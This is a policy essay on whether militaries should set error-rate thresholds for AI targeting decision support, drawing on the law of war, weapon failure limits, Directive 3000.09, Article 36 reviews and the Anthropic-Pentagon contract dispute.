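In September, the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. The finding covers Minab and a strike the same day on a sports complex in Lamerd, which killed 22 people. Central Command denies carrying out the Lamerd strike. The report is not legally binding. The White House and the State Department rejected it, according to an AP story in Gulf News, *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

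The mission concluded that the school was the intended point of impact, and that neither a stray missile nor an attack on the base next door explained the damage. It found that US forces had acted recklessly and had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, which went "beyond mere negligence" (quoted in Anzalone 2026, *UN Report*). Some headlines wrongly turned the conclusion about the point of impact into a claim that the United States had knowingly attacked a school. The investigators worked from 73 interviews, satellite images, videos and analysis of the munitions. Such evidence can show where the missiles hit and what was visible beforehand, but it is less direct evidence of what the planners knew than the Pentagon's own records would be.

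The Pentagon has not released the investigation's findings. More than two dozen Democratic senators demanded them in July, and the Pentagon replied that the investigation was continuing. Officials told Bloomberg in September that the report had been nearly complete for months. In October, according to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to withhold it until after the November midterm elections. By early December there was still no sign that it had been released. After a US missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, the Defense Department accepted responsibility and gave details in less than a month.

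### A correct summary of a wrong record

Maven's recommendation was unsurprising given the information it received. The record described a Revolutionary Guard facility, and the head of Central Command later testified that the school was on an active cruise missile base. A faithful summary of that record would have been false, as in the earlier example of a warehouse file that nobody updated.

Suppose a database holds 1,000 sites and labels 20 of them wrongly. A model that also makes its own mistakes on 1% of the entries produces about 30 errors in total. If the military replaces it with a model that reports every label faithfully, 20 wrong targets remain, but a test against the database will show no errors.

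To find the 20, testers need evidence from outside the database, such as a recent satellite image or a visit to the school's website. The United States already had some of that evidence for Minab. A language model might have detected that the analyst's 2019 remarks contradicted the old label, but only if it had access to both.

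## What the law of war requires, and the numerical limits militaries already use

No treaty sets a maximum error rate for choosing targets, so there is no legal figure to compare with the 20 wrong labels in the database example. The law of war instead requires attackers to check what they are about to strike and has rules for when they are unsure. The main text is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. But militaries have set numerical limits for some other dangers to civilians, such as mines that stay live and bomblets that fail to explode, and these limits offer some precedent for an error-rate threshold.

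### The duties in Additional Protocol I

The treaty's basic rule, distinction, allows forces to attack only military objectives, never civilians or civilian objects. Civilians lose this protection while they take a direct part in the fighting. Under Article 52, a building is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A barracks converted into a clinic would normally fail that test, even if a database still lists it as a barracks.

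Article 50(1) requires attackers who doubt whether a person is a civilian to treat that person as one. Under Article 52(3), if they doubt whether a place of worship, a home, a school or another normally civilian object is being used for military action, they must presume that it is not.

These presumptions protect people only if someone has a doubt. At Minab, the planners reportedly believed that the school was a Revolutionary Guard facility, so nothing prompted them to apply the rule. A fluent summary that leaves out a conflicting report could likewise keep an officer from having doubts.

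Article 57 requires people who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective. States usually take "feasible" to mean practicable or practically possible given the circumstances, including humanitarian and military considerations. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) divides the duty into four steps: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding whether the target is lawful, and confirming that the object about to be hit is the one the information describes. The Minab planners, who had an outdated record, appear to have failed at the reliability step. The duty continues until the attack, and the attacker must cancel or suspend the strike if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective.

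An attacker who takes every feasible precaution meets the duty to verify, even if the strike still hits a school. Skipping an easy check may breach the duty even if the target turns out to be lawful. An error rate measures outcomes rather than precautions, so a low rate cannot prove that officers met the duty. But a commander who knows that a system is often wrong will find it much harder to argue that further checks were unnecessary.

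Proportionality applies even when the target is lawful. The treaty allows only a "concrete and direct" military advantage to be weighed against the expected civilian harm. Lawyers judge the decision by what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information available at the time.

### States outside the treaty and the US position on doubt

The United States, Israel and Iran are not parties to the protocol. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* shows that the United States, Iran and Pakistan signed in December 1977 but never ratified, and it does not list Israel, India or Turkey. Many of the same duties, including the duty to verify, bind these states as customary law, the practices that states follow because they accept them as law. The rule on doubt has been more disputed, largely because of the United States.

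The Pentagon's 2015 Law of War Manual denied that customary law contained any presumption of civilian status. Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts, writing in Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* series, quote one of the earlier reasons: a presumption would probably increase the danger to civilians and undermine respect for the law. (The worry was presumably that fighters would have more reason to pose as civilians.)

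In July 2023, the Pentagon reversed its position. Commanders now "must presume" that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. Commanders may still attack despite some doubt if they act in good faith on that information and take feasible precautions. The Pentagon said that the law does not prevent them from "acting at the speed of relevance". In 2026, Sari still cited the 2023 text as the current manual.

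The treaty's rule is stricter if read literally, because it applies "in case of doubt" without specifying how much. Michael Schmitt, a law professor at West Point, argues in Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023) that the treaty's drafters never meant every doubt to rule out an attack. He also notes that the United States accepted the wording of Article 52(3) when it joined a separate protocol on mines in 1999, and told the Senate that the rule was already customary law for all weapons. The US government had therefore accepted a presumption in favour of schools long before the strike on Minab.

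### Certainty expressed in words

States describe the certainty they require in words rather than numbers, and their wording differs. The table draws on Sari's comparison of national manuals and on Just Security's *“Reasonable Certainty” vs “Near Certainty” in Military Targeting*.

| Standard | Who uses it |
|---|---|
| No "substantial doubt" | United Kingdom |
| More likely than not | Norway |
| "Reasonable certainty" | France, Spain and Israel; also the US military's definition of positive identification |
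| An honest, good-faith belief, not "mere speculation" | US Law of War Manual |
| "Near certainty" | US policy for some strikes on terrorism suspects away from active war zones |

Only Norway's wording implies a number, since "more likely than not" means above 50%. Lavender's reported 90% is well above that. If an army applied the standard alone to thousands of people, nearly half of those it attacked could be civilians. Norway's manual does not permit this, because it also requires attackers to take feasible precautions, but a standard written for one decision can allow many errors when software helps to make thousands.

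How strict a "near certainty" standard is depends on what the attacker must be nearly certain about. Under the Obama administration's guidance, forces needed near certainty that the approved target was present and that no civilians would be injured or killed. The first Trump administration reportedly lowered the standard for the target's presence to reasonable certainty and kept near certainty for civilian harm. According to Just Security, the Obama guidance did not set how certain officials had to be that the person was a lawful target. Subordinate military rules covered that. For a system that proposes names, the main question is whether each person is a lawful target, and near certainty about a person's location would not answer it.

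### The argument over turning words into a probability

Many specialists in the law of war resist setting a fixed number for how certain an attacker must be. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, criticised treating certainty as a single threshold that an attacker either meets or doesn't. In his later post, Schmitt argues that attackers may accept more uncertainty when a target is more valuable, and less when a mistake would do more harm. A commander might therefore fire on a suspected missile launcher that seems about to launch, on evidence too weak to justify bombing a suspected storehouse next week. Sari agrees that searching for a fixed threshold is misconceived.

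John Merriam, a US Army lawyer whom Just Security quotes, likewise argues that the certainty required depends on time and resources. At a high headquarters with ample intelligence, what is reasonable "may very well approach certainty". A small unit that has to decide quickly with little information needs much less certainty.

Geoffrey Corn, another scholar of military law, has proposed specific standards of proof for different situations, and argues that they would make the test of reasonableness easier to apply. He would require a very high standard against an irregular enemy outside an area of active combat. *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, a paper from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, similarly concludes that AI is likely to make some parts of targeting law more objective.

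Corn also wants the standard to vary with the situation, so the two sides are closer than they first appear. The objections to a numerical limit are strong if one number must cover every attack, but much weaker if the limit applies to a named task under stated conditions. Staff who use a language model to prepare a target list weeks before a war have time and intelligence on the targets, so even on Merriam's account they should be close to certain. A strict limit suits that task, and it would not have to apply to a patrol under fire.

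A more difficult problem is that an error rate describes a group of cases, while the duty to verify applies to each one. Sari notes that knowing rocket launchers are lawful targets does not establish whether the object on a sensor is a launcher or a lorry. In the case of Dragomir Milošević, a Bosnian Serb general, appeal judges at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia rejected an attempt to justify attacks by the character of the area and required a case-by-case assessment.

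Suppose 95 of every 100 buildings a system marks are lawful targets. An officer who sees a playground in a photograph of a marked building cannot rely on the 95% rate to approve the strike. An error-rate threshold can help a military decide whether officers may use the system, but officers still have to verify every target.

### Wolf's stages of verification

Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, breaks verification into stages and argues that attackers must take feasible precautions at each one. He uses Lavender as an illustration without assuming the reports about it are accurate. Some of the examples in the table are his, and the rest come from the cases described earlier.

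| Stage | What the attacker has to decide | Example of an error | What a decision support system needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal qualification | Which people or objects forces may lawfully attack | Treating civil defence workers as fighters | A lawful definition of the target group, set before the software searches for members |
| Classification | Whether this person or object belongs to that group | Marking a militant's brother because he uses the militant's old phone | A measured rate of false positives, and a human check that catches some of them |
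| Identification and location | Whether this is the same person or object, and where it is now | Bombing the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade in 1999, after mistaking it for another building | A separate measurement of how often it matches or locates the target wrongly |

In classification, the military first chooses a method, such as analysts alone or analysts with software. If analysts alone make fewer mistakes but work more slowly, the choice of method is a possible precaution. Wolf stresses that software is not necessarily less accurate.

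The military then chooses which features it will use to recognise a target. Some are facts that make someone targetable, such as carrying ammunition for an armed group. Others are proxies, such as belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant. Several weak proxies may be stronger evidence when combined. In Wolf's invented example, a person who shows all ten features has a 90% probability of being a lawful target, and a person who shows nine has a 75% or 80% probability, depending on which one is missing.

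Wolf's first precaution is to measure the rate of false positives that the features produce. A military needs this rate to estimate how much a further check would help. For example, a check that halves the number of false positives would spare 100 civilians if 200 of every 1,000 people marked are civilians, but only five if 10 are. Wolf treats a precaution as feasible when its humanitarian benefit outweighs its military disadvantage, so the law could require the check in the first case but not in the second.

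Cost does not excuse a sufficiently inaccurate system. Wolf argues that an extremely high rate of false positives, if human operators do not correct it, may make the attacks indiscriminate and therefore unlawful. He does not say what percentage would be extreme. He also uses "rate of false positives" for both the share of civilians whom the system marks and the share of marked people who are civilians. When civilians greatly outnumber fighters, the first can be 1% while the second is 50%, so a legal limit would have to specify which share it applies to.

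The human operator's job is to catch the remaining false positives. Operators can review the same data and judge whether the result seems right, or they can check a feature the software did not use. The reported check that each Lavender target was male is an example of the second method. Wolf calls the share of false positives that the operator catches the "detection rate."

A language model can combine all three stages in one sentence. "The armed group keeps its rockets in the warehouse on the north road" contains a judgement about the group, a claim about what the building is used for and a claim about where it is. A tester who scored the sentence only as right or wrong would not know which stage had failed. Wolf found little sign that states use AI to decide which groups are lawful targets. But an officer could ask a chatbot whether a site is a lawful target, and the answer might include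 a legal judgement that no lawyer had reviewed.

### The objection that numbers displace judgement

Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, warns that decision support systems may reduce proportionality to a calculation and push aside ethical and legal reasoning. She is concerned partly that commanders may stop thinking through each case when software produces many assessments quickly, and that a precise figure can make a doubtful decision look well founded.

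This objection is very strong for proportionality, because no inspector can visit a site afterwards and establish that the expected harm was "excessive". That word calls for a judgement about how to weigh lives against military advantage. A tester can check parts of the assessment, such as an estimate of how many people live in a building, but has no ground truth for the final judgement.

Whether a truck carries a rocket launcher is different, because someone can check by opening the truck. A system that makes this judgment will sometimes be wrong, whether or not anyone measures or states how often, and the people being bombed bear the consequences.

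Dorsey's worry still applies to how officers use the number. The officers who described Lavender said the 90% result led the army to stop examining the evidence for each name. A reviewer could guard against this by treating the threshold as a condition for using the system, not as a reason to check less.

Viveros Álvarez (2024), in *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support*, argues that an advertised success rate can be misleading because the performance of some systems changes as they keep learning. She adds that even a low error rate puts thousands of civilians at risk if the system proposes enough targets. Both points are sound. The first is a reason to repeat the test after each change, and the second is a reason to limit the number of errors as well as the rate, but neither is a reason to leave the rate unmeasured.

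In *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, Article 36, a British group named after the protocol's rule on legal reviews of new weapons, calls on states to stop using AI as a basis for target recommendations until new international rules exist. A low error rate would not satisfy the group, because it also objects to processing people as data to select them for attack.

### Failure limits for self-destructing mines

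One treaty already sets numerical limits of this general kind. The technical annex to the 1996 amended mines protocol of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons covers anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter from a distance, and those that troops lay outside marked and guarded areas. Governments must design these mines so that no more than 10% fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine also needs a backup that deactivates it, such as a battery that runs down, and no more than one mine in 1,000 may still work after 120 days.

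The unit counted under the annex is the activated mine, and a tester can determine whether each one still works. The annex does not specify a sample size or a test procedure, so governments decide how to show that their mines comply.

The percentage limits remain in force, although governments could delay compliance for older mines for up to nine years after the protocol took effect in 1998. Most states have since banned anti-personnel mines altogether under the 1997 Ottawa Convention. Five countries that border Russia (Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland) recently left that ban, so the protocol's limits matter to them again.

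If 100 of 1,000 mines fail to self-destruct, the backup has to disable 99 of them to leave only one active. A battery can do this because it runs down regardless of what went wrong with the main mechanism. An officer who checks a language model's summary is a less reliable backup, because both may rely on the same outdated record. So if a model is wrong 10% of the time and a checker misses 1% of errors in a separate test, a reviewer cannot conclude that only one in 1,000 answers will be wrong and go uncaught.

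### The US 1% limit on duds

Cluster munitions are bombs, rockets or shells that scatter many bomblets. Some bomblets fail to explode and can kill people who find them years later. In June 2008, US Defense Secretary Robert Gates ordered that after 2018, American forces would use only cluster munitions that left no more than 1% of their armed bomblets unexploded. The weapons had to meet this limit across the range of environments where the military intended to use them, and the policy allowed no waivers after the deadline.

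Testers fire the munitions on a range and count the duds. But bomblets fail more often in some conditions, such as on soft ground, so the rate on a test range may be a poor predictor of the rate in a muddy field. The Congressional Research Service, which advises US lawmakers, has reported that some manufacturers claimed failure rates of 2% to 5%, while mine clearance specialists often reported 10% to 30%.

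In November 2017, before the policy's deadline, Deputy Defense Secretary Patrick Shanahan replaced it with one that let the military keep its existing stocks until better weapons were available, with no fixed date. Commanders could approve the use of munitions with dud rates above 1%. For new purchases, the Pentagon would accept either the 1% rate or features that limit the danger from duds, such as rapid self-deactivation. In 2023, the United States sent Ukraine cluster shells with a dud rate that the Pentagon put at up to 2.35%.

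The requirement to meet the limit in every intended environment would work well for language models because it would stop a developer from passing the test on formal Arabic and then selling the system for use on a spoken dialect. Wrong targets would be harder to count than duds, which lie on the ground until someone finds them, because a bomb may destroy the evidence of the mistake. Manufacturers also produce the same shell for years, while the Pentagon moved to replace the model inside Maven within months. The fate of the 1% rule suggests that a government may drop a strict limit when the weapons it wants cannot meet it.

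### Casualty cut-off values

Militaries have also put numbers on expected civilian deaths. Before a planned strike, US staff prepare a collateral damage estimate from the weapon's likely effects and information about how many people may be nearby. For some operations, the military set a non-combatant casualty cut-off value, and a commander had to seek approval from a higher level if the estimate exceeded it. The value was reportedly 30 in the 2003 Iraq war, and in some later operations it was zero.

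Corn has explained that these values were meant to make commanders refer difficult decisions to their superiors, not to define how much harm was lawful. A strike could still be disproportionate below the value or lawful above it.

The number refers to predicted deaths, so testing it would mean comparing the predictions with what investigators found after the strikes. That comparison depends on whether anyone investigates and how well they do it. The predictions can also leave out some causes of harm, such as secondary explosions.

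By 2018, the Pentagon had dropped cut-off values from its doctrine and described them as ineffective. Dorsey treats them as an example of what can go wrong when a number becomes part of a legal judgement. Once a commander hears that 20 deaths are below the limit, 20 may begin to seem acceptable, even if using a different weapon or striking later would have spared most of those people. The allowances for Gaza that Israeli officers described show how high such limits can be.

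A cut-off value cannot serve as an error-rate threshold because it assumes that the target is correct. Suppose software wrongly marks a civilian who is alone in his house. The staff count him as a fighter, so they estimate zero civilian deaths and the strike passes even the strictest cut-off. Referring decisions upwards could still be useful for a language model. For example, a military could require a senior analyst to review any proposed target whose supporting records conflict or are more than a year old. At Minab, such a rule would have sent the school's entry to someone with a specific reason to look for a newer photograph.

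## Who approves these systems and what the rules ask for

Only someone with the right authority can impose a rule that sends old records to a senior analyst or caps a language model's errors. A buyer can write a limit into the contract, testers can check whether the system meets it, and lawyers can make it a condition of their approval. A commander then decides whether to accept the remaining risk, and all of these people may have to decide again when the developer changes the model. The main published American and allied rules call for reliability, but none gives a maximum error rate.

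### Contract terms and the Anthropic dispute

A contract could require a developer to meet a measured error rate, but the best-known contract dispute of 2026 was about which uses a developer could forbid.

Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of a court opinion. The company objected to autonomous weapons largely because, it said, current models were not dependable enough to select and attack targets without a person. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts, which was incompatible with both prohibitions. On 24 February, he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three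 days to accept, and Anthropic refused. The strikes on Iran, during which Maven ran on Claude, began the day after the deadline.

On 3 March, Hegseth formally declared Claude a "significant supply chain risk". Three days later, the Pentagon ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled for Anthropic, calling the Pentagon's designation of the company as a supply chain risk "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Her order still left the Pentagon free to drop Claude and choose another supplier, according to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon in a separate case about excluding Claude from its supply chain, with the majority finding "ample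 support" for the exclusion under a 2018 procurement law (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

On 13 October, Anthropic asked that court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case.

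Neither side's preferred contract would have limited errors in decision support. Anthropic's prohibition covered weapons that attack without a person's approval, so it did not stop officers from using Claude's summaries to choose targets. "Any lawful use" would not have limited errors either, because the law of war sets no maximum error rate. Sarah Shoker, who formerly led OpenAI's geopolitics team, and Dorsey argue in *Testing the Limits* that AI companies' "red lines" set a very low bar and distract from the targeting tools the companies are already helping to build.

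The Pentagon reasonably objects to letting a supplier decide which military operations are acceptable, since the supplier answers to its owners and not to voters. But reliability is a factual question, and the developer often knows more than the buyer about where its model fails. A contract could require the developer to disclose error rates for each task and leave the decision about use to the military. If a model is too unreliable to choose targets alone, as Anthropic argues, then the safety of using it for decision support depends on how many of its errors people catch.

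### Which systems Directive 3000.09 covers

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out that the directive does not ban autonomous weapons, contrary to some news reports. The directive requires commanders and operators to be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and sets out how the Pentagon must test and approve such weapons.

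The directive excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", so a language model that summarises intelligence seems to fall outside it. But the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon system includes weapon systems that use autonomy to identify potential targets, point them out to operators or rank selected targets, as long as an operator chooses what to attack. Maven does much of this, so whether the directive applies to it depends on whether the Pentagon treats it as part of a weapon system or as separate software that supplies information to one.

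CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. That would bring more of Maven under the directive's testing rules, but it would not automatically trigger the toughest review, in which three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before use. Semi-autonomous weapons and some defensive systems are exempt, and the deputy defense secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

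CSIS also reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline passed in early September, and no revised text seems to be public. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* reports that a 2023 law requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees of any change within 30 days, so Congress should hear of a revision even if it isn't published.

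### What the directive requires on reliability

Testing under the directive must provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who tries to defeat it. The previous version required testing to "ensure" this. Scharre, a defence analyst at the Center for a New American Security, called the new wording a softer requirement (2023). It is also more realistic, since testing cannot guarantee that a system will never fail. But testers cannot pass or fail a weapon on "sufficient confidence" without knowing how many failures are acceptable and how sure the Pentagon wants to be.

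The directive requires the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee establishing "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy in weapon systems. This is the closest the directive comes to an error-rate threshold, and it gives no figure. The same official must oversee "concrete, testable requirements" for the parts of a weapon that do not use AI. For the AI, the directive calls for testable requirements that put the Pentagon's ethical principles into practice, and for tests that the AI is robust "according to design requirements". If the designers never specify a false positive rate, a system could pass those tests without anyone measuring that rate.

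One of the ethical principles, that AI should be "reliable", requires each capability to have "explicit, well-defined uses" and to be tested for those uses throughout the system's life. This principle suits a language model well. "Helping analysts" is too vague a use to test, but "summarising Arabic intercepts about buildings on a proposed target list" is specific enough for someone to collect cases and count errors.

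The directive aims to reduce "unintended engagements", which it defines as force against people or objects that commanders or operators "did not intend to be the targets". This definition suits a missile that turns towards the wrong ship, but it fits decision support badly. A false record can lead a commander to deliberately attack a building that he wrongly believes is a legitimate target, as apparently happened at Minab. Read literally, the definition might not count such a strike as an unintended engagement, even though the target was a false positive. A threshold for decision support would have to count wrong beliefs about targets as well as weapons that miss them.

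### The testing gap and the case for speed

Several offices share responsibility for testing. The under secretary for research and engineering oversees testing during development. The director of operational test and evaluation sets standards for realistic trials and judges whether the weapons the office oversees meet them. The Pentagon's AI office issues guidance on testing the AI itself, and the armed services do much of the testing. In 2025, Hegseth cut the staff of the operational test office by about half.

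Shoker and Dorsey argue that developers' tests of language models do not fill the gap. Companies largely set their own safety standards, and the tests they use to decide whether a model is safe enough to sell do not cover the law of war or military decision support. Laws requiring companies to assess catastrophic risks have tended to focus on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Most company tests also examine the model under calm, controlled conditions, but an officer in a war may have seconds to judge its answer while a superior waits for more targets.

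For this reason, Shoker and Dorsey want testers to examine the whole system, including the data, the screen, the officers, the chain of command and the pace of work. This is more demanding than testing the model alone, but it matches how errors happened in the reported cases. A trial could include outdated records, like the one for Minab, to see whether anyone notices them.

They also object to the loss of people whose job was to protect civilians. The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, a Pentagon office that advises commands on reducing civilian harm, had roughly 40 staff in January 2025 and nine by the end of the year. (Shoker and Dorsey describe this as a cut of about two-thirds, but the drop is about 78%.) The Pentagon also reduced or ended other work to reduce civilian harm. Hegseth has ordered a second "ruthless review" of the military's legal corps, whose lawyers advise commanders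 on strikes.

The Pentagon offers software as part of its answer. Its report to Congress says the centre developed a "civilian environment layer" for Maven and that an AI assistant cut the time needed to validate information about civilians by 97% in an Army exercise. Shoker and Dorsey note that nobody has independently verified the claim and that saving time is not the same as improving accuracy. The figure does not show whether the assistant is as accurate as the staff were. If it is, nine people could do far more checking than before, but if it misses families that a specialist would have found, its speed could spread the mistake across many more strikes.

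The Pentagon's broader case for speed is that delay also carries risks. Its AI strategy of January 2026 says that moving too slowly is riskier than using AI that is imperfectly aligned with its users' aims, and calls for new models to reach users within 30 days of their public release. An enemy may adopt similar tools first, and a missile launcher that nobody finds in time can kill soldiers and civilians. The directive says that reducing failures does not mean "achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets".

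This argument supports fast testing better than it supports weak testing. If the Pentagon keeps a set of realistic cases with known answers, its staff can run a new model on them within 30 days, and the directive already encourages automated testing tools. Trials with officers under time pressure take longer to organise, so staff with a 30-day target would be most tempted to skip them, even though they are the tests that show whether people catch the model's mistakes.

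### What an Article 36 review involves

Lawyers review a new system in a separate process from testing. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires member states to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon, means or method of warfare "in some or all circumstances". States must do this when they study, develop, acquire or adopt one.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) sets out the main steps of this review. Reviewers first decide whether Article 36 applies. They then look for a specific rule against the weapon, such as a treaty ban. If they find none, they ask whether its normal or expected use would break a general rule, such as the duty to distinguish civilians from fighters. They do not have to consider every possible misuse.

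The review of a decision-support system depends heavily on what counts as expected use. If a military plans to process thousands of targets a day with a small staff, it should expect analysts to check recommendations hurriedly. Reviewers should examine the system on that basis, even if the developer expects an analyst to read the evidence behind every recommendation.

A state that buys a system must do its own review and cannot rely on the seller's claims or another government's approval. The reviewers are lawyers, so they need engineers to explain the test results. Buchan warns that good results may not be enough when nobody can explain how a system reached them, because its compliance "may be more luck than judgement". Training data may not match the battlefield, and a system that keeps learning may change after the tests. An enemy may also tamper with the system's inputs, for example by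 making a school bus look like a military transport. These are reasons to test a language model on unfamiliar and deliberately misleading cases before lawyers rely on its score.

Reviewers can also approve a system with conditions. Buchan imagines an armed vehicle that distinguishes civilians from fighters accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but does much worse otherwise. The reviewer could give commanders a checklist restricting its use to those conditions. For a language model, the conditions could be a list of languages, a maximum age for records and a false positive rate measured on a named task. Article 36 neither requires nor prohibits setting such numbers.

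More than 170 states belong to the protocol, but Buchan cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries are known to review new weapons. Governments usually keep the results secret. The United States and Israel conduct reviews although neither belongs to the protocol. The United States does so as a matter of policy and denies that customary law requires it.

### The dispute over decision support

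A chatbot that summarises reports is not a weapon in the ordinary sense, so the dispute is about whether it counts as a "means" or "method" of warfare. A common definition of a means of warfare is equipment that is not itself a weapon but has "a direct impact on the offensive capability" of a force. Buchan concludes that, under this definition, Lavender, Gospel and Where's Daddy? all need a review because they help people find and identify targets, even though people make the final decisions. Klaudia Klonowska puts more weight on the argument that such systems are at least methods of warfare, which would also make a review necessary.

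The United States is less likely to reach that result because its policy covers only "weapons or weapon systems". Buchan quotes a 1979 US Army regulation that limits a weapon system to the weapon and components with "a direct injuring or damaging effect", which a language model does not have. The Netherlands and Switzerland would also include a targeting sensor that is a critical part of a missile system. Buchan treats Israel's Iron Dome air defence as one weapon system because nothing interrupts the process from detection to interception. Maven is harder to classify because a person interrupts the process but can order a strike in the same program that proposed the target.

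The practical worry about a broad definition is that lawyers would have to review every tool that affects a battle, including maps and email. Buchan limits his definition by excluding software that only maps terrain or helps aircraft and ships navigate. He would include a surveillance system if it collects and processes information for targeting.

It seems better for reviews to cover software that proposes people to attack, because it can affect civilians more than a new rifle would, and a human decision at the end does not remove the effect of what the software left out. The same general-purpose language model may write supply orders and summarise target files, so reviewers would have to approve its use in targeting, not the model as a whole.

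### The commander's decision to accept the risk

After the tests and the legal review, a commander still decides whether to use the system in a particular operation. Directive 3000.09 requires combatant commanders to use the weapons it covers in a way consistent with their design, testing, certification and operator training. If a system was tested on tanks in open country, a commander who used it to find fighters in a city would have trouble meeting that requirement.

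The directive's definition of failure leaves room for judgement about risk. The directive aims to reduce the chance of unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", but does not state what level is acceptable. The reported decision to adopt Lavender's lists was a judgement about what risk was acceptable.

Commanders can make informed decisions only if they receive the system's detailed test results. If the tests found that a model makes twice as many mistakes in one dialect as in another, a commander briefed only on the average would underestimate the danger of using it where people speak the harder dialect. A reviewer's checklist of the kind Buchan describes could bring these details into the rules of engagement, the orders that govern when forces may fire. It would also record what the commander knew, which matters to investigators after a strike goes wrong.

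### Review after changes

Article 36 applies to "new" systems, so lawyers disagree about how often they must review software that keeps changing. Australia's guide extends legal reviews across the working life of autonomous weapons. Buchan disagrees and thinks a state must repeat the review only after a material change to the system or a change in the state's legal obligations. Under this test, a lighter drone with the same functions would not need a new review, but defensive cyber software would if its developers modified it to attack enemy networks.

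Directive 3000.09 requires a new senior review of an autonomous weapon if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially from those already approved. It also requires staff to monitor all covered weapons for changes that call for more testing.

Replacing Claude with another company's model inside a targeting system should count as a material change under Buchan's test, since the new model will make different mistakes. Smaller changes are harder to classify. A supplier may update a model without renaming it, a programmer may rewrite its instructions for summarising reports, or a user may change a setting, such as Lavender's cut-off score, while the software stays the same.

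A more serious weakness of the material-change test is that a system can become less accurate without being changed. Rules that linked Gazans to phones, for example, would have become less accurate as people changed phones. Only repeated measurement can detect that decline. A full legal review after every software update would take lawyers a great deal of time, and most updates would not change their conclusion. But a military could repeat the tests after every update and at fixed intervals, and send the system back to the lawyers if the results became worse than those they had approved.

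### British, NATO and international texts

Other governments have published principles that cover more than weapons. Britain's JSP 936, a 2024 defence directive on dependable AI, implements ethical principles that the Ministry of Defence adopted in 2022. NATO adopted principles of responsible use in 2021. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, expressly includes decision support systems but is not legally binding.

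| Text | What it asks for on reliability | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | "Sufficient confidence" from realistic tests | None |
| British principles behind JSP 936 | Performance within acceptable limits, with regular checks | None |
| NATO principles | Well-defined uses, with testing throughout the system's life | None |
| Political Declaration | Rigorous testing within well-defined uses, throughout the system's life | None |

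The four reliability clauses are worded so similarly that an army could satisfy them all with one error-rate threshold. Because none defines how much testing is enough, an army could also claim to satisfy them without setting a threshold.

In December 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in the military domain. It affirmed that international law applies throughout the life of such systems but set no standard for testing them. A separate series of summits, Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), has produced voluntary commitments. At its February 2026 meeting in Spain, 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed a document that supports risk assessments and robust testing. The United States and China did not endorse it.

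### Proposals in Congress

American lawmakers have moved towards binding rules, but mostly for autonomous weapons. In June 2026, Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed put forward the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a bill that would set requirements for how the Pentagon reviews and verifies autonomous weapons and other AI capabilities. Including other AI capabilities matters for language models because a rule limited to weapons could miss them.

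The annual defence authorisation bill is a more likely route into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Senate's draft for 2027 contains new rules on autonomous weapons and military AI but largely supports the Pentagon's wider use of generative AI. The House committee's shorter version would require the Pentagon to update its directive and consider many of the same issues. The association considered the new rules' prospects uncertain. In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still urged lawmakers to include strong safeguards in the final bill.

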